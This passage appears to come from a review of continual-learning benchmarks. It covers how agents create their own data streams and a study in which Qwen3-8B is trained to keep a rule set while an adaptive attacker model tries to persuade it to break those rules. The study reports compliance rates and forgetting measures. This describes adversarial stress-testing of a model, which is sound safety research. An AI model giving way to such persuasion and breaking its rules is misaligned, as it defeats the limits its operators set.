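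Agents add a difficulty that image streams don't have. Korte and colleagues point out that an agent partly creates its own stream. Two systems may get the same database questions, but each learns only from the queries it chooses to run. A better score may therefore come from exploring more usefully, remembering more, or both.

Asawa and colleagues didn't test systems that update the model's parameters. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) did, using a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which had to follow a set of rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. Qwen3-8B followed the rules in 27% of cases before training, 75% after the best form of parameter training, and 24% when it was instead given earlier examples in its input. This doesn't contradict the other benchmark, because full histories may work better for larger models or for tasks with facts to look up.

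The test by Fallah and colleagues also reuses an older design. They randomly selected 100 scenarios from one category, divided them into five groups of 20, and calculated forgetting from an accuracy matrix, as in the image tests. The groups don't differ systematically, so they resemble Lee and Storkey's balanced pieces more than a sequence of new tasks. The main source of change is the attacker, which adapts as the model improves. Repeating the experiment with a fixed attacker would show how much of the forgetting comes from the changing attacks and how much from training on one group at a time.
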